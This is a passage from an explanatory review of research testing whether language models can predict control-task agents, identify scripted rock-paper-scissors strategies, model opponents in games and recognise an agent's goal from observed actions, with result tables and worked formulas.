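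Lu and colleagues suggest that naming a bin requires additional arithmetic. If so, Llama3-8b's average score of 4 per cent is weak evidence of what it could infer about the agent. A model may estimate reasonably well how hard the agent will push but still answer incorrectly because it makes a mistake converting that estimate into a bin.

### Which way the numbers move

To answer the questions about states, the models only had to say whether each number in the state would increase, decrease or stay the same, not calculate the next position or velocity. However, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about every number.

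The table compares the scores with flipping a coin between "increase" and "decrease" for each number. This comparison does not come from Lu and colleagues. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the true value always changes, so the chance of getting all n numbers right is ½ⁿ.

| Task | Question | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8b | Llama3-70b | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (2 numbers) | Next state | 37% | 34% | 41% | 25% |
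| MountainCar (2 numbers) | Last state | 32% | 22% | 35% | 25% |
| Acrobot (6 numbers) | Next state | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Acrobot (6 numbers) | Last state | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Pendulum (3 numbers) | Next state | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Pendulum (3 numbers) | Last state | 5.4% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 12.5% |

The models predicted the next state better than coin flips in MountainCar but worse in the other two tasks. Their near-zero scores in Acrobot partly reflect the strict scoring, which counts a prediction as correct only if every number in the state is right. MountainCar has two such numbers and Acrobot has six, so being right about each number 80 per cent of the time, independently, would give a score of 64 per cent in MountainCar but 26 per cent in Acrobot. Even so, a score of 0.4 per cent in Acrobot corresponds to being right about each number only about 40 per cent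 of the time.

The Acrobot scores are also too low to say which model was better. Over about 300 steps, guessing by coin flip would get about five predictions right on average, and a score of 0.4 per cent means about one correct prediction.

A model can do worse than a coin flip if it often answers "stay the same", because physical quantities like these rarely stay exactly the same from one step to the next. Guessing at random among all three options would score about 11 per cent in MountainCar, 0.1 per cent in Acrobot and 4 per cent in Pendulum, and most of the models' scores are better than that. Whether the models beat chance therefore depends on whether they deserve credit for avoiding an answer that common sense should rule out.

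The 41 per cent score in MountainCar beats random guessing but is still poor, because the prompt contains the formula and a careful reader should get every answer right. The velocity goes up or down depending on whether the engine or gravity has the larger effect. Between positions of about −0.66 and −0.39, near the bottom of the valley, the engine has the larger effect, so a push left lowers the velocity and a push right raises it. Further up either slope, gravity has the larger effect whatever the agent does, until the car is close to the flag. At each step, the position moves in the direction of the new velocity.

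The models predicted changes in position more accurately than changes in velocity. Lu and colleagues suggest that language models are good at something like linear regression, and that the MountainCar equations are almost linear. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt states the current velocity, whose sign nearly always gives the direction in which the position will change, except when the car is turning round. A model could therefore get the position right without considering the agent's action. The spacecraft's height was similarly easier to predict because it descends in most steps.

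Model size made less difference to predicting the effects of actions than to predicting the actions themselves. Llama3-8b matched or beat GPT-3.5 on some results, including in Acrobot. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding the effects of actions depends more on the state's complexity than on model size.

Language models have had more success with environments made of separate objects and symbols. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested what a language model could infer from sequences of actions and observations with meaningful names removed. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) In every run on three simple grid worlds, the model worked out what each action did. In a fourth, where the agent had to unlock a door, it usually identified the key, the states of the door and the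 action that opened it. In a world of stacked blocks, it inferred that one action picked up the last block in a stack and another put it down, although nothing in the data mentioned blocks.

The model did much worse on an easy version of Minesweeper, a puzzle about locating hidden mines. It counted the actions correctly but misjudged what they did, and its guesses about the game varied from run to run. In the grid worlds, it consistently mistook the marker showing the agent's position for part of the scenery, such as a door or a fixed object. So a language model can learn what the actions do and still fail to recognise which part of the record is the agent.

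### Mistakes in the written reasoning

Lu and colleagues hoped that language models could explain agents to people, so they also read the models' replies. For 50 steps of MountainCar, they showed each model the last four states and actions and asked whether a proposed next action made sense. Only some of the proposed actions were the ones the agent took, so a model could not do well just by agreeing. The reviewers sorted the mistakes into six types, and one reply could contain several.

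| Type of mistake | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8b | Llama3-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Faulty logic | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Misreading the history | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong physics | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong mathematics | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Missing information | 9 | 10 | 13 |

In total, Llama3-8b made 104 mistakes, Llama3-70b made 42 and GPT-3.5 made 29. One common mistake, which all three models made, was to warn that the car might overshoot the flag. The run ends as soon as the car reaches the flag, so going too fast does no harm. The concern would be sensible for a real car, and Lu and colleagues attribute it to common sense that the models share.

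Other mistakes were misreadings of the interaction history. GPT-3.5 wrote that the agent had been pushing right to gain momentum when its last three actions were all pushes to the left. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8b also sometimes interpreted action 0 as "no push" when it means "push left", which changes the meaning of the whole history.

The "missing information" category covers replies that missed why the car had to go left first or when it should turn round. The reviewers considered this a fairly human mistake and noted that the agent sometimes made it too.

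The quality of a model's reasoning was not a reliable guide to the accuracy of its predictions, or vice versa. Llama3-8b often ignored minus signs, for example, but according to Lu and colleagues this seldom made its final decision much worse. GPT-3.5 often explained that the agent needed to go left to build up momentum, while Llama3-70b rarely mentioned this and Llama3-8b never did. Yet Llama3-70b was the best at predicting the agent's next action.

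Lu and colleagues scored the same 50 judgements in two ways. A human reviewer decided whether each one was correct, regardless of what the agent had done, and an automatic check compared each one with the agent's choice. GPT-3.5 scored 60 per cent with the reviewer and 67 per cent with the automatic check. Llama3-8b scored 40 and 52 per cent respectively, and Llama3-70b scored 67 and 65 per cent.

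The two methods disagree when the agent does something odd. Suppose the car is rolling right fast enough to reach the flag, and the agent pushes left for one step. If the prompt proposes a push left and the model calls it a mistake, the reviewer marks the answer right and the automatic check marks it wrong. If the model approves of the push, the marks are reversed.

The automatic check is the better measure of how well a model predicts an agent. Someone who works with an agent needs to know what it will do, including its mistakes. The reviewer's score instead measures how well the model understands good driving, which helps spot those mistakes.

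The gap between the scores also gives a rough idea of how often the agent acted oddly. Llama3-8b's two scores differ by 12 percentage points, so the reviewer must have disagreed with this supposedly optimal agent on at least 6 of the 50 steps. In the journal version, Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' existing beliefs about the best behaviour limit their understanding of agents. A model that uses its knowledge of the task to predict good driving will get the odd steps wrong.

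Lu and colleagues say that the models compare similarly under both methods, which supports using the automatic one. Llama3-8b did come last both times, but the other two models swapped places, and with only 50 steps, their automatic scores differ by about one answer. If the prompts proposed the agent's real action about half the time, tossing a coin would score 50 per cent, so Llama3-8b may have been guessing.

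### Sequences with a hidden state

Research on a simpler prediction problem suggests that language models can find patterns in long sequences, even though the results so far might imply otherwise. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested language models on sequences from hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, a state that the observer never sees produces a visible symbol at random at each step and then may change.

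This is a reasonable simplified picture of an agent that switches between strategies. Suppose an agent has a left-going mode and a right-going mode, and stays in its current mode with probability 0.9 at each step. In left-going mode it steps left 80 per cent of the time, and in right-going mode 20 per cent. An observer who sees only the steps has to keep track of which mode is more likely. If the observer knows all the probabilities, the best prediction is

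P(next symbol is o) = Σⱼ B(j, o) Σᵢ A(i, j) bₜ(i)

Here bₜ(i) is the probability that the agent is now in mode i, given everything seen so far. A(i, j) is the probability of moving from mode i to mode j, and B(j, o) is the probability that mode j produces symbol o. Each Σ sums over all modes. After each new symbol, the observer updates b using Bayes' rule.

If the observer starts with no idea of the mode and sees one step left, the probability that the agent is in left-going mode rises to 0.8. The agent may have switched since, which lowers that to 0.74, so the probability that the next step is also left is about 0.64. After a second step left, the probability of another left rises to about 0.70. After a long run of left steps, a single step right only reduces it to about 0.56. Left is still the better guess, but a rule that repeats the last action would predict right, so predicting this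 agent well requires remembering more than its last step.

Dai and colleagues created 234 such processes, each with 2 to 64 hidden states and 2 to 64 symbols. They gave open models from the Qwen and Llama families sequences of up to 2,048 symbols, without further training. They compared the models' predictions with those of the Viterbi algorithm, which was given the true probabilities and used them to find the most likely sequence of hidden states.

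When the processes were not too random and did not stay in the same state for too long, the language models predicted the next symbol with close to the theoretically optimal accuracy, and the probabilities they gave to all the possible symbols were close to the true ones. They also learned faster and more reliably than standard statistical methods, including one to which Dai and colleagues gave the number of hidden states. The language models did poorly on very random processes and on ones whose hidden state had a long-lasting influence, but the Viterbi algorithm was also less accurate on these.

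Dai and colleagues then tested whether a language model could predict animals' choices. In one experiment, mice saw a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to choose a side, earning water if they chose correctly. After seeing more than 1,000 trials from a mouse, the language model predicted the mouse's choices with an average accuracy of 86.2 per cent. A model that neuroscientists had designed for this task, which assumes that mice switch between hidden strategies, achieved 82.2 per cent. A much simpler model, which assumes that the mouse mostly follows the stimulus but has occasional lapses, achieved about 79 per cent. The simplest model therefore achieved most of the language model's accuracy, but the language model's improvement was still useful.

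The language model did much worse with rats that were still learning. These rats had no stimulus to guide them, and the chances of a reward on the left and right drifted, so each rat had to keep adjusting to its recent rewards. Longer histories improved the language model's predictions only slightly, and they remained much worse than those of a specialised model that researchers had found through an extensive computer search. Dai and colleagues suggest that the learning process may be too complex for current models to infer from examples alone. This matters for reinforcement learning because an agent in training also changes its behaviour as rewards come in. Lu and colleagues avoided that difficulty by recording agents that had finished training.

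Model size does not easily explain the contrast with Lu and colleagues' results, because one of Dai and colleagues' main examples used a model with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, slightly fewer than Llama3-8b has. But the tasks also differed. Dai and colleagues' sequences consisted of a few repeated symbols instead of decimal numbers with minus signs, and they were often much longer than a MountainCar run. Their models also did not have to write out any reasoning, because the researchers could read the probabilities of the next symbol directly. Dai and colleagues name continuous values as an unsolved problem for this approach, and MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum all involve continuous values.

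Good predictions also came without an explanation. Dai and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving between states are difficult to extract from a language model, even when it predicts the sequence almost perfectly. A scientist studying a mouse's strategies would learn little from correct predictions of its choices alone.

A follow-up study, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 open language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models to find out how the language models make their predictions. No single algorithm matched them in every setting. The researchers ruled out one method that explicitly estimates the probabilities of the hidden process, because it learned in a noticeably different way from the language models. Three kinds of algorithm remained plausible.

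Two of these use only a fixed number of recent symbols. The linear version adds up a separate contribution from each symbol, while the non-linear version treats each combination of symbols separately. With eight possible symbols and a window of four, the linear version has 32 inputs and the non-linear version has 4,096. The third kind, called spectral, uses the frequencies of short groups of symbols to build a running summary of the past, which serves much the same purpose as the probabilities b in the formula. A language model that used a spectral method would be tracking something like a hidden state, while one that used a short window would be closer to the rule of repeating the last action, though with a longer memory.

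Dai and colleagues also found simple patterns in the networks' internal activity. Altering these patterns changed the predictions, and the patterns varied with the type of hidden process. So the same language model may predict one sequence by tracking something like a hidden state and another by a more limited method. The early layers contained some of the relevant information, but later layers did not use it. Finding information inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network's predictions depend on that information.

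## Recognising a strategy and continuing it

A language model that can predict an agent's next action may still be unable to state the rule the agent follows or take over from it. Repeated games are convenient for testing these abilities because an experimenter can program a player whose rule fits in a sentence. Rock, paper, scissors also needs almost no arithmetic, so it avoids the decimal numbers and minus signs that caused trouble in MountainCar.

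### Equal counts, different rules

The table shows nine rounds of the game, with R for rock, P for paper and S for scissors. After a random first move, the copier plays whatever the opponent played in the previous round. The random player ignores the opponent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | P | R | S | S | P | R | R | S | P |
| Copier | P | P | R | S | S | P | R | R | S |
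| Random player | R | S | R | P | S | P | P | S | R |

The copier and the random player each play every move three times, so an observer has to look at the order of the moves to tell them apart. The copier repeats the opponent's previous move in all eight rounds where it can, while the random player does so in three. A random player would match all eight with a probability of 1 in 6,561, so an observer who started with even odds should now be almost certain that the copier is copying. The copier will play paper in round 10, and an opponent who has noticed the pattern can win with scissors.

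Asking a language model to continue the copier's moves could test whether it can name the strategy, match its marginal distribution, or follow its rule. A model that answers "copier" and then writes random moves can name the strategy but hasn't followed it. A model that writes equal numbers of each move in random order matches the marginal distribution but gets about two thirds of the moves wrong. A perfect imitation can have different move frequencies from the original record, because if the opponent starts playing rock every time, so will the copier.

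### Naming the player

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, tested these abilities separately. For the first test, they wrote a list of 19 players. Sixteen play each move at a fixed frequency. One always plays scissors, for example, and another plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Of the remaining three, one copies the opponent's last move, one plays the move that beats it, and one plays the move that loses to it. Each game included at most one of these three. The language model received the list and the full record of a game, and had to identify both players. The test used 150 games at each of four lengths, from 100 to 1,000 rounds.

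Wang and colleagues tested seven model configurations: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two modes. They call the DeepSeek model "DeepSeek Reasoner" when it reasons at length before answering and "DeepSeek Chat" when it doesn't. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at a low reasoning setting. Stronger models than any of the seven were available by late 2026.

All seven were less accurate on average with rule-followers than with fixed-frequency players, although for GPT-5 the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows how many rule-followers each of four configurations detected.

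| Model | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82% | 88% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 42% | 48% | 44% | 14% |

Longer histories did not improve identification and often made it worse. As the games grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, all seven models became less accurate with fixed-frequency players, and nearly all became less accurate with rule-followers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy with fixed-frequency players fell from 72 to 30 per cent. Longer histories had also lowered some scores in Lu and colleagues' control tasks.

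The records contained enough information to do much better. Wang and colleagues ran a maximum-likelihood baseline, a short program that calculates how probable the observed moves would be for each player on the list and picks the player with the highest probability. It was 100 per cent accurate at every length.

That perfect score is surprising for the shortest games. One player on the list plays rock, paper and scissors 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the time, and another plays them 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time. If each move were an independent random draw, as Wang and colleagues describe, the first player's moves over 100 rounds would look more like the second's about one time in nine. The generated games may have matched their target frequencies more closely than independent draws would. The score is not surprising for the rule-followers, because nine rounds are enough to make a copier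 obvious.

A hundred rounds are already far more than enough to identify a rule-follower, so the other 900 add very little except more text to read. The result about history length therefore shows that extra text confuses the models, but not how they would cope with an agent whose rule only becomes clear after 1,000 steps.

The models may have relied too much on counting. When Wang and colleagues laid out 100-round games as a table, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 72 to 98 per cent for fixed-frequency players but fell from 58 to 29 per cent for rule-followers. Some prompts encourage counting. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) set a similar task and included a copier among its strategies, but its instructions were to compute each player's approximate move frequencies and find the closest match. An observer who did only that would probably mistake the copier in the nine-round example for a random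 player.

### Continuing the game

In a second test, four of the configurations read 1,000 rounds between a rule-follower and a fixed-frequency player, named both, and wrote the next 1,000 rounds. DeepSeek Reasoner named both players correctly in 78 per cent of the 120 games, GPT-5 in 56 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 26 per cent and DeepSeek Chat in 18 per cent. These scores did not differ significantly from those in the naming test, so having to write a continuation didn't noticeably affect recognition.

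The models followed the player's rule more closely when they had named the player correctly, but some continuations followed the right rule even when the name was wrong.

A wrong answer could also look right by the measure that people are most likely to check. Wang and colleagues compared move frequencies using total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(move) − q(move)|

Here p and q are two sets of frequencies, and Σ adds up the differences over the three moves. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the players have no moves in common. For example, the distance between 50, 25 and 25 per cent and 48, 26 and 26 per cent is 0.02.

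Among 282 strategies that the models identified wrongly, 41.8 per cent still had move frequencies within 0.02 of the true player's, and 62.1 per cent were within 0.10. One likely reason is that a copier takes on its opponent's frequencies. If the opponent plays rock half the time, so does the copier, and a model that mistakes the copier for a random player that favours rock will get the frequencies almost exactly right. Judging the continuation only by its move totals would miss this mistake.

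Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models could apply the rules at all by giving them the true history and asking for only the next move, so that an early mistake could not cause later ones.

| Model | Next-move accuracy where it had named the player correctly | Next-move accuracy in all games |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
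| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

A random guess would be right a third of the time. Always naming the rule-follower's most common move would be right about 58 per cent of the time, if its opponent was equally likely to be any of the 16 fixed-frequency players. Three of the 16 play only one move, which makes the rule-follower completely predictable, and 12 more have a favourite that they play half the time. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 clearly used the rule, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek Chat did no better than always naming the most common move, so their overall scores are no evidence that they used it.

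Wang and colleagues then tested DeepSeek Reasoner on players whose rules depended on moves from more than one round back. One such player looks at the opponent's last two moves and plays the missing one, so after rock and paper it plays scissors. DeepSeek Reasoner still usually named these players correctly, and many of its moves fitted their rules, but it produced fewer 100-round runs without a mistake. Rules that used both players' moves from only the previous round caused no such drop, so the difficulty came from looking further back. Counting only perfect runs exaggerates that difficulty, because a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete 100 moves without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time.

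### Longer memories, with and without the rule

The last experiment removed the opponent and the familiar names. A random process produced a sequence of the letters A, B and C, where each letter's probabilities depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. The language models read 256 or 2,048 letters and continued the sequence. In one condition they had to work out the process from the letters, and in the other the prompt also gave the rule and its probabilities.

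Because the process is random, no single continuation is correct. Wang and colleagues instead scored how much better the true rule explained the model's letters than the overall letter frequencies did:

score = average of [log q(letter | context) − log q(letter)]

Here q(letter | context) is the letter's true probability after the letters just before it, and q(letter) is its overall frequency.

Suppose B follows A, C follows B and A follows C, each with probability 0.8, and every other transition has probability 0.1. Each letter then makes up a third of the sequence. Writing B after A adds log(0.8 ÷ ⅓), or about 0.88, while writing A or C there subtracts about 1.20. A continuation that follows the true probabilities averages about 0.46 per letter. One that has the right letter frequencies but ignores the context averages about −0.51.

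Always choosing the most likely letter gives a continuation that scores 0.88, higher than a faithful one, even though it replaces the random process with the fixed cycle ABCABC. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities in the continuation with the true ones. Some models scored well on the first measure but poorly on the second, so they were using the context without reproducing the process.

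When each letter depended on up to four predecessors, the models often did better than the overall letter frequencies. When it depended on eight, most models did much worse on both measures. Three letters allow 6,561 contexts of length eight, and even the longer sequence of 2,048 letters could show only some of them, so no reader could have recovered all the probabilities from it. But a simple program that counted what followed each context, and used shorter contexts when it had not seen the full one, came closer to the true probabilities than any of the language models.

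Giving the models the rule did not consistently solve the problem. This does not show that they would also fail to apply a simple rule such as "copy the opponent's last move", because a complete table for contexts of length eight has 6,561 rows, and the model has to find the right one before writing each letter.

### Testing guesses about an opponent

An agent that plays the game itself can use its guesses about an opponent to choose moves, then check those guesses against what the opponent does. Researchers call this opponent modelling. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-4. The paper tests it in video games where, for example, a player collects coloured objects that stand for rock, paper or scissors and then challenges an opponent. The system had no advance information about the opponent's strategy.

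After each encounter, GPT-4 writes a guess in plain English, such as "my opponent plays the counter to my last move". The prompt includes the best earlier guesses so that GPT-4 can revise them. It then predicts the opponent's next choice separately under each of the five highest-scoring guesses. Once the opponent has chosen, the program updates the value V of each guess:

V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. A guess's value starts at 0 and, if its predictions keep being right, rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. Once the value is above 0.7, the program accepts the guess, plans around it and stops asking GPT-4 for new ones. One wrong prediction would then reduce the value from 0.76 to 0.23, and GPT-4 would start proposing guesses again. This lets the system notice when an opponent changes strategy, but it can also make the system drop a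 correct guess about an opponent who sometimes acts at random.

The table shows the average rewards in a few situations for the system, the best competing language-model agent, and OPRE, a reinforcement learning method designed to adapt to other players. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Opponent or partner | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
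| Always rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 0.2 |
| Counters the player's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| Skilled partner in a cooking game | 628.3 | 402.9 | 21.5 |
| Always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| Tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |

The system earned more than the other agents in all nine versions of the two-player rock, paper, scissors game. With only five runs per version, though, its lead against the opponent that counters the last choice could be due to chance. Its reward was around zero or below before it accepted a guess, and consistently positive afterwards. Versions of the system that didn't score their guesses earned less, which is better evidence that the testing helped than the comparison with other agents.

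In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other, OPRE earned more in eight of ten situations. Cross, Xiang and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected objects faster, and that a fixed policy can do well in this game without identifying the opponent. Reward therefore depends partly on skills unrelated to understanding the other player.

A follow-up by Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, replaced the video game with plain rock, paper, scissors. Seven scripted opponents followed their rules 90 per cent of the time, and 218 people had already played 300 rounds against one of them. People won 58 to 67 per cent of rounds against the four opponents with the simplest rules, but did no better than chance against the most complex one. The system, now using GPT-4o, won 74 to 77 per cent of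 rounds against three of the simple opponents but failed against the fourth, the copier. It often misidentified the copier as playing the move that beats its own last move, and then lost more than chance would predict. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3 solved this problem but created others.

When Cross, Brockbank and colleagues told the system each opponent's strategy in words, it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven. So GPT-4o could usually apply a correct description, and its main difficulty was thinking of one. Asking it for more guesses didn't help unless the researchers also changed the kinds of strategy it considered. More recent methods, such as *SOM* (2026), also separate modelling how the opponent decides from predicting its next move.

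### Earning more without predicting better

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) reports the largest comparison with people, which tested 2,099 language-model "agents" and 251 human participants in two games. The agents were separate runs of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, and the researchers collected their choices between August and October 2025.

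In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A language model or a person played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee expected it to do. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while the other models earned much less.

Asking those three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own increased their earnings. GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 to 27.8, DeepSeek's from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini's from 14.2 to 22.4. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but DeepSeek's were not, and Gemini's were significantly worse than chance.

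The question probably helped by changing the models' habits. Without it, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5 per cent of rounds and DeepSeek in 1 per cent, which made them very easy to catch. Both varied their choices much more when asked the question, and across all the groups, those that switched more often tended to earn more. Gemini and DeepSeek therefore improved their play without being able to predict what the employer would do next.

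The other game was rock, paper, scissors against programs with three levels of sophistication. Roughly, a level-0 player doesn't consider how its opponent reasons, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level, and only its results improved as the opponent became more sophisticated. DeepSeek's results got much worse.

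Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategic thinking to the players' choices. By this measure, GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above its opponent, while people did so reliably only against the simplest opponent. The evidence that this reasoning produced GPT-5's winnings is weaker, because within each group, players who more often reasoned at the right level didn't earn significantly more. The best-fitting model can also describe a player's behaviour poorly. For DeepSeek in the inspection game without the prediction question, the best fit was a simple reward-learning model, which worked in 66 per cent of rounds when the researchers ran it, while DeepSeek worked in 1 per cent.

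The comparison with people was also uneven, because the language models could see the last ten rounds in every prompt, while people had to remember them. But ten rounds is a short record for finding a pattern, so the models might have done better with more.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measures earnings and predictions separately. In its game, each player chooses one of two options. A seeker wins if the choices match, and a hider wins if they differ. If the opponent will choose the first option with probability 0.55, a seeker who estimates 0.95 makes the same choice as one who estimates 0.55, so a player can do as well as possible with a very poor forecast.

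Xie and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good play against six opponents. The results varied by opponent. Against the most sophisticated one, the model earned more in both roles than it had before training, but on six recorded games its probabilities for the opponent's next choice were less accurate than answering 50 per cent every time. Asking a model to predict the opponent's choice before making its own didn't always help. It improved GPT-5.4's results as hider, but made a larger Qwen model much worse against an opponent that repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one.

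GPT-5.4 was also better at using information about an opponent than at extracting it from the history. On 54 decisions from recorded games, it picked the best option 66.7 per cent of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3 per cent of the time when it was given the correct figure. The sample is small, but the result resembles GPT-4o's improvement when Cross, Brockbank and colleagues described the opponent's strategy to it.

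### From scripted players to learned policies

Scripted players make the observer's task easier than it would be with a trained agent.

Wang and colleagues' models chose from a list that always included the true player, so they did not have to think of the right strategy themselves, which was where the GPT-4o system had most trouble. Their baseline's perfect score also depends on the list. Nobody has a complete list of the policies that training might produce in MountainCar, so no short program could check every candidate in the same way.

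A trained policy may have no short description that is also complete. "Copy the opponent's last move" fully describes a strategy, but the simple rules for MountainCar fail to predict some of the agent's pushes. A language model could give the best available summary of such an agent and still continue its run inaccurately.

Learned policies, unlike scripted ones, can also behave differently in states that are rare in the record. A scripted copier still copies against an opponent it has never faced, so a model that has identified its rule in one game can predict its moves in any other. The CoinRun agent had a habit of running past the coin that even a perfect continuation of its training runs would not have revealed.

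These tests also provide little evidence about agents that are still learning. One of Xie and colleagues' six opponents is a simple reinforcement learner, but it only tracks how rewarding two options have been. This is much simpler than a neural network that chooses a force from the angles and speeds of a robot arm.

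## Inferring what an agent is trying to achieve

An observer can predict most of a MountainCar agent's pushes without knowing that the agent is trying to reach the flag. Researchers have tested whether language models can infer goals as well as rules by asking them to pick the goal from a list or to write a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

### Actions that no plan can avoid

Picking an agent's goal from a list of candidates is called goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests four language models on this task. Each problem consists of a domain, a starting state, a list of candidate goals and a list of observed actions. The domain lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The observed actions are in order, but some may be missing, and the observer never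 sees the states in between.

One of their domains is Blocks World, in which a robot hand rearranges lettered blocks. The hand holds one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. In one problem, blocks U, T, R, K and C start on the table. The agent picks up U, stacks it on T, then picks up C and stacks it on U. The candidate goals include a tower of three blocks (C on U on T) and a tower of four (C on U on R on T).

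Gusmão and colleagues compared the language models with a conventional program that uses landmarks, a method that Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi published in 2020. A landmark is an action that any agent with a given goal must take sooner or later, whichever plan it follows. Each goal gets a score:

score = landmarks of the goal among the observed actions ÷ all landmarks of the goal

The table gives the scores for the two towers, with the landmarks worked out by hand.

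| Candidate goal | Landmarks | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on U on T | Pick up U, stack U on T, pick up C, stack C on U | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| C on U on R on T | Pick up R, stack R on T, pick up U, stack U on R, pick up C, stack C on U | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

The program returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie. Here it would correctly choose the tower of three. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning itself, but a program can find an approximate set quickly, and after that it only has to count.

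The score is not a probability, and it can favour one goal without good reason. If the observer had seen only that the agent picked up C, the scores would be 1/4 and 1/6. The program would again choose the shorter tower, even though both towers require that action.

### Four language models and a counting program

The benchmark's observed agents follow plans for known goals, so every problem has a correct answer. Besides Blocks World, Gusmão and colleagues used Campus, a small domain; Driverlog, a delivery domain with drivers and trucks; and Dock-Worker Robots. Campus problems have two candidate goals and plans of about five actions. Blocks World problems have about 20 candidate goals, and Dock-Worker Robots plans average 52 actions. The observer saw roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of each plan, with the missing actions chosen at random.

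The prompt contained the whole problem but no solved examples. The language model had to score every candidate goal between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then list every goal with the highest score, then explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those listed.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, its much newer GPT-5.4, its small open model GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, but stronger models existed by late 2026. The table shows averages over all the problems, first with 10 per cent of the actions observed and then with 100 per cent.

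| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% | Accuracy, 100% | Goals listed, 10% | Goals listed, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 24% |

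A recogniser can achieve perfect accuracy by listing every candidate goal, so precision penalises longer lists. An answer scores 1 divided by the number of goals listed if it includes the true goal, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the chance of picking the true goal by choosing at random from the goals listed.

With 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-OSS was more accurate than the landmark method but less precise. It was also less precise at 30, 50 and 70 per cent, and became more precise only when given the whole plan. Its long lists of possible goals were still better than chance. In Blocks World, with 10 per cent of the actions, it listed 6.6 of about 20 goals on average. A random list of that length would contain the true goal about a third of the time, but GPT-OSS's lists contained it 63 per cent of the time.

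Precision can also penalise a correct answer. With 10 per cent of the actions, the observer of a Blocks World problem sees fewer than two actions on average, and these may fit many goals equally well. The observer should then list all of those goals, which lowers precision. The landmark method's lists are short partly because its fractions rarely tie. A fairer test would compare the models' scores for all the candidate goals with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, but Gusmão and colleagues evaluated only the list of top goals.

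Most of the ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the whole plan, because the plan ends with the goal achieved. Even then, GPT-5.4 missed the true goal in about one in five problems, and GPT-4o missed it in more than half.

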